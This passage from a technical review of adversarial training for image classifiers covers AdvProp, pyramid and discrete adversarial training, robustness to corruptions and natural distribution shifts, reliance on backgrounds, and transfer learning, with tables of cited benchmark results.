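With an attack budget of 4/255, B0 is slightly less accurate than its standard version, while B7 is more accurate than it is at 1/255, and it reaches 85.3% at 6/255. Small networks may lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks. The main results use the best budget for each network, chosen by accuracy on the same validation images. The gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points for the smaller networks could therefore partly reflect that choice. The gains of 0.6 or 0.7 points for the larger networks hold at several budgets and are more convincing.

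AdvProp also worked with other attacks. B7 reached 85.3% with no limit set on the perturbation, although five steps of 1/255 can only change a picture slightly. With only basic augmentation, B7 scored 84.0%. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen transformations such as rotations, added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. For B0, AutoAugment helped more than AdvProp.

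The accuracy of a still larger network, EfficientNet-B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, a record at the time for models trained without extra data. The network narrowly beat a model that had about nine times as many weights and was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

### The accurate branch is not robust

Xie and colleagues did not report testing these models under attack. The closest available test is in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the joint loss at 8/255, weighting clean and adversarial images equally. It then tested the trained network with each set of normalisation layers. It also tried separating only the statistics (μ and σ) or only the learned scale and shift (γ and β).

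| Normalisation | Layers used at test time | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Everything separate | main (as in AdvProp) | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Everything separate | auxiliary | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Only scale and shift separate | main | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Only scale and shift separate | auxiliary | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
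| Only statistics separate | main | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |
| Only statistics separate | auxiliary | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |

With the main layers, which AdvProp keeps, the network has almost no robustness. With the auxiliary layers, it is robust but loses 12 points of clean accuracy, even though nearly all its weights are the same. This network is much smaller than an EfficientNet-B7, and its 94.91% accuracy is no better than the 95.09% of Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18. The ImageNet models could therefore behave differently, though this is unlikely.

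The auxiliary layers, which are trained on attacked pictures, also lower accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. When Xie and colleagues tested B7 with these layers, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.3%, which is below the 84.5% of standard training. B0's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7%. AdvProp avoids this loss by discarding the auxiliary layers.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, measured both branches of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with an attack budget of 16/255. The main branch was 0.4 points more accurate than a standard network, which scored 78.9%. The auxiliary branch classified 38.3% of attacked pictures correctly after 2,000 steps of PGD, close to the 39.2% of a network trained only on attacked pictures. The attack had to make the network return a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any mistake, so 38.3% is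 not comparable with RobustBench scores.

One network can contain both an accurate classifier and a robust one, but a user has to choose between them without knowing whether a picture has been attacked. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) raises this objection to AdvProp, which would need an oracle to pick the right layers for each picture. AdvProp is good evidence that training on adversarial examples can raise accuracy, but the network that gained accuracy probably wasn't robust.

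### Why separate layers help

The CIFAR-10 table also casts doubt on the mixed-statistics explanation. When Zhang and colleagues (2024) used shared statistics for both kinds of picture and separated only the scale and shift, they got nearly the same results as with fully separate layers. Separating only the statistics produced two branches with similar robustness, neither of which came close to 94.91% clean accuracy. In another experiment, at 16/255, they swapped the statistics used to normalise attacked and unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 22.51% to 22.40%.

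Zhang and colleagues also question the evidence that clean and adversarial pictures have such different statistics. Xie and Yuille had found large differences between the statistics in the two sets of normalization layers. But the layers also had different scales and shifts, which affect the features that later layers receive. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scale and shift for both kinds of picture, the statistics were close. Random noise of the same size as an attack changed the statistics about as much as the attack did.

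*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the older view by comparing two ResNet-26 models, one trained on unaltered pictures and the other on attacked ones. The models' statistics differ, but this could be because their weights also differ, rather than because of the pictures themselves.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the joint loss gives the network two tasks, accuracy on unaltered pictures and robustness on attacked ones, and that a separate scale and shift for each task lets the network adapt its shared features to both. This fits their results better than the explanation based on mixed statistics. But they tested it where the joint loss brings no gain over standard training, so it doesn't explain why AdvProp makes large ImageNet models more accurate.

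Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (2026) extends the same design from two settings to a continuous range by computing a scale and a shift from the expected budget. It scored below the standard model on unaltered pictures in all six of their comparisons. A separate scale and shift can therefore limit the loss of clean accuracy without producing a gain.

### Vision transformers

AdvProp can't be applied directly to vision transformers because they don't use batch normalisation. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2022) kept the joint loss but changed the attack. Large changes to individual pixels can destroy the object in a picture, while a large change in brightness leaves it recognisable. The new attack therefore combines three perturbations: one changes each pixel separately, and the other two change whole blocks of 16 by 16 or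 32 by 32 pixels.

The fine perturbation can change a pixel value by up to 6/255, and the perturbation to the largest blocks can change it by up to 20 times as much, or 120/255. Changes that large are far outside the usual threat models, and Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern.

The attack also pushes each picture towards a randomly chosen wrong label. When it only pushed pictures away from the correct label, the network learned to recognise that label from the perturbation itself and did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones.

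They trained a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer, on ImageNet:

| Perturbation during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.92% |
| Random, pixels only | 79.72% |
| Random, pyramid | 80.06% |
| Adversarial, pixels only | 80.42% |
| Adversarial, pyramid | 81.71% |

Random perturbations of the same form add at most 0.14 points, so nearly all of the 1.79-point gain depends on choosing the perturbation adversarially. The method also improves results on all six evaluation datasets of unusual or damaged images.

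The gain depends on applying dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to the attacked pictures as well as the unaltered ones. Researchers usually apply it only to the unaltered pictures, but Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same parts for both. Without dropout on the attacked pictures, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79.43%, lower than after training without attacked pictures.

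Model size also affected the result. For ViT-Ti/16, a much smaller transformer, training with attacks on pixels alone lowered clean accuracy from 64.27% to 62.78% under strong ordinary augmentation, but raised it from 63.58% to 64.66% under weaker augmentation. A small network may be unable to handle strong augmentation and pixel attacks together. The pyramid attack raised accuracy at both augmentation strengths.

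*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes an idea from language models, where adversarial training often improves accuracy. An altered sentence is still made of real words and may resemble a typing error that people make, while pixel noise rarely occurs in photographs. The method uses VQGAN, a network that represents a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed "codebook" of visual patterns and can turn the grid back into a picture.

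1. VQGAN encodes and rebuilds the training picture.
2. The classifier computes how to change the rebuilt picture to increase the loss.
3. The method adds that change to the original picture, without a limit on its size.
4. VQGAN encodes and rebuilds the result, which may now use different codebook entries, and the classifier trains on it.

This raised the clean accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 79.91% to 81.46%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 76.52%. In the same comparison, Pyramid Adversarial Training reached 81.68% on the ViT-B/16, while AdvProp reached 79.54%, slightly less than standard training.

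The gain in clean accuracy may not come from the adversarial step. Mao and colleagues found that clean accuracy was high even when they trained on reconstructed images with no perturbation, and that larger perturbations improved robustness but lowered accuracy somewhat. The perturbations seem to add some robustness, since the models did better under AutoAttack than models trained without them. But standard models do so poorly under AutoAttack that a model can beat them without being robust in the usual sense.

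The other main test, the one-step FGSM attack, is a poor measure of robustness. AdvProp raised the transformer's accuracy under FGSM from 44.32% to 72.38%, but on DamageNet, a set of images attacked in advance using other networks, accuracy rose only from 45.24% to 45.48%.

### Cost and adoption

AdvProp uses about seven times as much compute per batch as standard training because it runs five attack steps and two training passes. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the same figure as the upper limit for the pyramid method. They reduce the compute by learning a single perturbation for the whole dataset and updating it with the gradients that each training step already computes to update the weights.

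In one setting, the shared perturbation raised accuracy by 1.97 points to 74.87% in 26.6 hours of training. A one-step version of the original pyramid attack raised it by 0.62 points and took 36.5 hours. When the baseline accuracy was about 79.8%, the shared perturbation raised it by at most 0.44 points.

It is uncertain how widely leading training recipes have adopted adversarial examples. Developers have reason to hesitate because the extra computation is large and the gain can shrink when the model is already strong. When Mao and colleagues applied their method to a ViT-Huge already pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, clean accuracy rose only from 86.90% to 87.02%. More data has also raised accuracy well beyond AdvProp's record of 85.5%, to 91.0% for CoCa. The case for adversarial examples is stronger when extra data are unavailable, or when performance on unusual pictures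 matters more than another fraction of a point on ImageNet. Even with extra data, pyramid training raised accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35% for a ViT-B/16 that Herrmann and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.

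## Accuracy on images unlike the training set

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but it can raise or lower accuracy on out-of-distribution images, depending on how they differ from the training set.

A synthetic corruption is a change that a program makes to an existing picture, such as adding noise or fog. A natural distribution shift arises when people collect unmodified photographs in a new way, such as photographing objects at home instead of downloading pictures from the web. A spurious cue is something that often appears with a class but isn't part of it, like the grass in photographs of cows. A classifier that relies on grass may not recognize a cow on a beach. These categories overlap because photographs from a new source often have different backgrounds. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps such changes of background and style separate from adversarial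 robustness, and the experiments below support this separation.

### Noise, fog and image frequency

Adversarial training improves accuracy on images with some kinds of corruption and lowers it on others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern with the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels and carry fine detail, such as sharp edges.

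Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. Blur mainly removes high frequencies. Random noise also affects them most, because it has equal energy at all frequencies while a photograph has most of its energy at low ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies. The network should therefore do better on noisy or blurred pictures and worse on foggy ones.

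They tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. They trained one network with random Gaussian noise and another with AutoAugment's transformations, except those for brightness and contrast. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
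| None | 96.26% | 87.25% | 93.69% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 92.33% | 78.34% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | 83.08% | 85.60% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 80.46% | 76.21% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 79.07% | 88.40% |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.55% | 83.71% | 92.29% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | 89.83% | 70.66% |
| JPEG compression | 80.09% | 85.41% | 90.78% | 81.42% |
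| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | 88.35% | 89.39% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 92.44% | 96.35% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 57.03% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 71.94% | 94.63% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.28% | 80.95% | 82.92% | 86.13% |

Adversarial training raises accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but lowers it by 17 on fog. Whether the adversarially trained network is better overall depends on the measure. Its average accuracy is 3.7 points higher than the standard network's, but its mean corruption error is also 8% higher. Yin and colleagues calculate mean corruption error relative to the standard network, which gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the standard network handles easily. On fog, for example, the adversarially trained network's error rate is 2.7 times as high (27% versus 10%).

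The robust network is already 9 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so some of the losses have little to do with the corruptions. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowers the robust network's accuracy more than the standard network's, by 14.6 points compared with 6.3. Reducing the contrast, for example, lowers the robust network's accuracy by 10.3 points and the standard network's by 14.0.

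Yin and colleagues also tested the frequency explanation more directly. They added a single wave of fixed size to each picture and varied the wave's frequency. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the robust one.

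Another test used a network with no adversarial training and placed a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies. Accuracy on glass blur rose well above the standard network's, to 87.70%, while accuracy fell to 81.91% on fog and 69.17% on contrast. Removing high frequencies is therefore enough to produce much of the pattern.

The same explanation fits the loss of clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images that kept only high frequencies and looked almost blank to people. These networks still classified more than 50% of similarly filtered test images correctly. A network that doesn't use such detail loses useful information, much as it does when it stops using the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described.

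Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on actual fog. At the highest severity, its accuracy fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies.

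PGD's perturbations were spread over all frequencies when it attacked the standard network, and were mostly low-frequency when it attacked the robust one. This helps explain why compressing a picture to remove fine, high-frequency detail is a poor defence.

The pattern may also vary between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on the fog and contrast corruptions. This differs from the result on CIFAR-10-C, where average accuracy was higher.

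### Smaller budgets for corrupted pictures

Part of the disagreement may come from the perturbation budget. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) points out that earlier researchers tested published robust models without adjusting the budget. Those models were built to resist attacks, so their budgets may be wrong for corruptions.

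A ResNet-18 with standard training reached about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The table shows how accuracy changes with the ℓ2 budget, which is usually set to 0.5.

| Corruption | Standard | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
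| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy is highest at a budget of 0.1, which is too small to change every colour value by even half a step out of 255. Accuracy on noise and glass blur peaks at a larger budget. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls even at 0.01, which supports the frequency explanation better than Yin and colleagues' contrast result does.

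Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points and raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points. As the budget grows, the loss of clean accuracy eventually outweighs the benefit, so the most adversarially robust model is not the best choice for corrupted images.

It is surprising that such a small budget helps, because the corruptions are much larger. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average ℓ2 size of 2.2 to 5.3, depending on severity, which is 22 to 53 times the budget. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the decision boundary away from the nearest attack also moves it further away in most other directions. Corruptions aren't chosen to cross the boundary where it is nearest, so they can be much larger than an attack before they cause an error.

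The benefit was far smaller on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ budget and to 48.4% with the best ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 model was slightly less accurate than the standard model on mild corruptions (70.1% against 70.9%) but more accurate on the most severe ones (27.9% against 25.4%). Averaging across severities hides this reversal. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) criticises earlier benchmark studies for not analysing each level of severity.

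Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gains. When they used four other corruptions instead, accuracy on the test corruptions stayed the same. A larger WideResNet-28-10 also gained about 10 points on CIFAR-10-C, so the benefit on that dataset seems real.

Adversarial training also brought the CIFAR-10 model's confidence closer to its accuracy on corrupted pictures. With ℓ2 training, the average difference between the two fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On unaltered pictures, the difference rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.7 points.

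### Effective robustness

A robust model may score lower than a standard one on unusual pictures simply because it is less accurate on all pictures. To separate this from the effect of the shift, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

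Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy we would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β by converting each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line across many standard models.

Suppose a standard network gets 76% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 64% on pictures from a new source, a drop of about 0.58 in log-odds. If every standard network drops by the same amount in log-odds, one with 64% accuracy on ordinary pictures, or log-odds of about 0.58, would fall to log-odds of about 0 on the new pictures, which is 50% accuracy.

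Now take a robust network that gets 64% on ordinary pictures and 53% on the new ones. Its effective robustness is 53 − 50 = +3 points, so it lies above the trend line. But anyone who replaced the standard network with it would lose 11 points on the new pictures. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

where f′ is the robust model and f is the standard model it replaces. They argue that a useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

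*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which can reverse the ranking. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.84 for the standard network and 0.83 for the robust one. Low ordinary accuracy alone can also produce a low ratio. A standard network with 64% ordinary accuracy would have a ratio of 0.78, even though it follows the trend exactly.

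### Photographs from new sources

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained ones, on several natural distribution shifts. These included ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure; ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects in varied settings; and video frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

For standard models, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the other models, effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05). The correlation was −0.26 on ObjectNet, and 0.30 and 0.36 on single frames from the two video datasets. Resistance to attacks therefore poorly predicts how well a model handles new photographs. Robustness to synthetic corruptions was not a much better predictor on ImageNetV2, with a correlation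 of 0.24. On ImageNet-A, methods meant to improve robustness made little difference.

Adversarial training did better when the natural change resembled an attack. Taori and colleagues tested models on a chosen frame from each video and its near neighbours, which look almost the same to people, and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so their answers changed less between frames than expected from their ordinary accuracy.

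The robust models were still usually less accurate than the standard models they would replace. For ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. A user who wants the right answer on every frame would usually do better with the standard network.

The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One model trained against PGD, with extra components that suppress noise in its features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so its accuracy on renditions was higher in absolute terms. This is only one model, and the extra components may have contributed to the gain. Kireev and colleagues also tested their small-budget ImageNet-100 models on renditions, and the standard, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models all scored 33.2%.

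Distribution shifts also affect a model's resistance to attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of 706 robust models on attacked images under 23 dataset shifts, and also tested the models against 6 kinds of attack they had not been trained on. Robustness often fell severely. Models that were more robust on the ordinary test set were generally more robust on the shifted datasets too, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the relationship was almost perfectly linear.

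Gains in adversarial robustness on the usual benchmarks therefore tend to carry over to attacked images from other sources, though robustness on those images is lower. Li and colleagues predict from the linear trend that existing methods are unlikely to become highly robust under distribution shift. They found that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation can help.

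### Reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make models depend more on spurious cues. One might expect the reverse, since attacks and unusual backgrounds both exploit patterns that people would ignore.

Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number. Some of its inputs are core features, which determine the correct output. Others are spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. They prove that the expected loss under attack is

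$$L = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where σ_θ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ is √(2/π) and c₂ is 1 − c₁². The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest that an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction. It depends on the size of the model's weights θ, measured in a norm that matches the attack. Against an ℓ2 attack this is the Euclidean length of θ, and against an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights.

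Relying on a spurious feature can make a model more robust to attack. Suppose the correct output is x₁, a core feature, and a background feature x₂ almost always equals x₁. Without an attacker, linear models with weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) predict about equally well. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker must split its budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which uses the background. If the background changes so that x₂ is zero, that model predicts only half the correct value.

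An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight brings no benefit. But putting all the weight on the background feature does help if that feature has a larger scale. Suppose x₂, the background feature, is usually three times x₁. A model with the weights (0, ⅓) depends entirely on the background, but it predicts correctly in training, and the attacker can move its prediction by only ε/3.

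Adversarial training can therefore make a classifier rely more on a background that is irrelevant to the label, if that background is hard to alter within the perturbation budget. But the theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, and in a photograph they can be hard to separate.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations, with five perturbation budgets for each norm.

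ImageNet-9 sorts pictures into nine broad classes and has versions with replaced backgrounds. One version takes each new background from another picture of the same class, and another takes it from a picture of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than the standard networks. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

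Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds are on land and water birds are on water. Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained a new final layer on these pictures. Putting birds on the wrong background lowered accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than for the matching standard network. The drop generally grew with the budget.

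Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture and compared the effects. As the ℓ2 budget grew, models became relatively less sensitive to the object. The ℓ∞ models showed this on RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, but not on a dataset with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers suspect that backgrounds are a weaker cue when there are many similar classes, which would fit their theory about scale.

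Their evidence from ObjectNet is less convincing. They divided each model's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found that this ratio was lower for robust models, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C was roughly constant. They conclude that robust models do worse specifically when backgrounds and other spurious cues change. But Taori and colleagues found that standard models' accuracies on ImageNet and ObjectNet fall along a straight line when both are expressed as log-odds. Along such a line, a less accurate standard model can also have a lower ratio, as in the invented example above.

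Lower clean accuracy could also enlarge the drops on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, since neither comparison includes a standard network as inaccurate as the robust ones. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy under both norms, but the increase in reliance on backgrounds was much more consistent among the ℓ2 models, as the theory predicts.

A spurious cue can make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes a slight red tint, and most in the other five a slight green one. When the tint predicted the class more reliably, networks trained on these pictures were more accurate both with and without an attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain without one. The test pictures had the same tints, so this robustness would help little where the tints were missing or reversed.

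### Shape and texture

If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, the network should also rely less on texture and more on shape. It can still rely more on backgrounds, because a shoreline or a row of trees also has a shape.

Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in a picture but keeps the shapes, so it indirectly tests whether a network relies on shape. On an ImageNet-100 version, Kireev and colleagues measured 16.6% accuracy for a standard network, 18.1% after ℓ∞ adversarial training and 17.7% after ℓ2 adversarial training. The gains were small, but so were the perturbation budgets. AdvProp also raised accuracy on stylised pictures. The strong result on ImageNet-R is consistent with greater use of shape, since a sculpture of a dog has a dog's outline but not its fur. None of these tests measures shape reliance directly, which would require pictures whose shape and texture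 belong to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

Greater reliance on shape may not raise clean accuracy. Geirhos and Michaelis argued that it improves both accuracy and robustness, and Kireev and colleagues tested a network trained with stylised pictures:

| Test pictures | Standard network | Network trained with stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
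| Corrupted | 47.5% | 53.7% |
| Renditions | 33.2% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet-A classes | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Stylised | 16.6% | 62.5% |

The large gain on stylised pictures is unsurprising, because the network trained on pictures like these. Accuracy also rose on the corrupted pictures and the renditions, but it didn't change on ordinary ones. The gains may not come from relying more on shape, since stylised pictures also make the training set more varied, and variety alone could help with corruptions.

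### Training without an attacker

Someone who only wants better accuracy on corrupted images can often get it without adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10-C table from Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment had higher average accuracy than adversarial training, slightly raised clean accuracy, and did better than standard training on every corruption except pixelation.

Kireev and colleagues compared more methods on a ResNet-18. One of them, AugMix, blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. The version below also penalises the network for giving different outputs for different blends of the same picture.

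| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

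AugMix beats adversarial training on both datasets, and it raises clean accuracy on ImageNet-100. The scores for training with Gaussian noise are somewhat inflated, because noise is also one of the test corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one fixed strength to every CIFAR-10 training picture, the network adapted to that strength and scored only 80.5% on corrupted pictures. Leaving half the pictures unaltered largely fixed the problem.

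RLAT is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the features inside the network as well as the picture. Adding it to AugMix, already a good augmentation method, raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet-100, but somewhat lowered accuracy on clean ones.

These gains may not extend to natural shifts. AugMix without the penalty scored 31.5% on the ImageNet-100 renditions, below the standard network's 33.2%. Taori and colleagues found that training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on single frames from YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points, but that no such augmentation helped consistently across datasets.

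Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several of the natural shifts tested, and its effects were modest. On ImageNetV2, the largest improvement reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million pictures had no positive effective robustness. Training on smaller parts of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of pictures alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

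*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* cites evidence that CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, also owes its robustness mainly to the variety of its training data. Yin, Kireev, Moayeri and their colleagues used convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, so their experiments don't show whether adversarial training would have the same effects on CLIP's image encoder or on vision transformers. Herrmann and colleagues' gains with a transformer don't settle this, because their perturbations far exceeded the usual budgets.

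## Transfer to new tasks and the quality of learned features

How much a robust network helps with a new task depends on which of two main methods engineers use to adapt it. In fixed-feature transfer, they replace the last layer with one for the new classes and train only that layer, so the new classifier can only combine features the network already detects. In full-network transfer, they also replace the last layer but retrain every weight on the new pictures. This takes more computation but is usually more accurate, and it depends less on the original features because training can change them.

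### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues tried both methods on 12 datasets. Their source models were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and two wider ResNet-50s (WideResNet-50-2 and WideResNet-50-4, two and four times as wide). They trained each on ImageNet in the standard way and adversarially with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The table compares the best standard network with the best robust one, averaged over ten runs. They picked the best budget in separate runs, so the robust networks' gains don't come from having more candidates to choose from.

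| New dataset | Training pictures | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 32,677 | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
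| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,030 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 15,420 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Textures | 3,760 | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 75,750 | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

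With fixed features, the robust network scores higher on every dataset, by 14 and 21 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by 0.1 to 6.8 points on the others. After full retraining, it scores 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on eight datasets, and the two networks are within 0.2 points of each other on the other four.

Robust networks were also slightly better starting points for finding objects in pictures. Salman and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and locating them accurately. Switching from a standard network to a robust one raised the score from 52.80 to 53.87 on the PASCAL VOC dataset, but only from 39.80 to 40.07 on COCO, a larger dataset. A slightly different standard ResNet-50 did marginally better on COCO than the best robust one, so the gain on that dataset may not mean much.

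### The best budget is usually small

The networks that transfer best are often barely robust. This table gives the fixed-feature accuracy of the ResNet-50 at several ℓ2 budgets.

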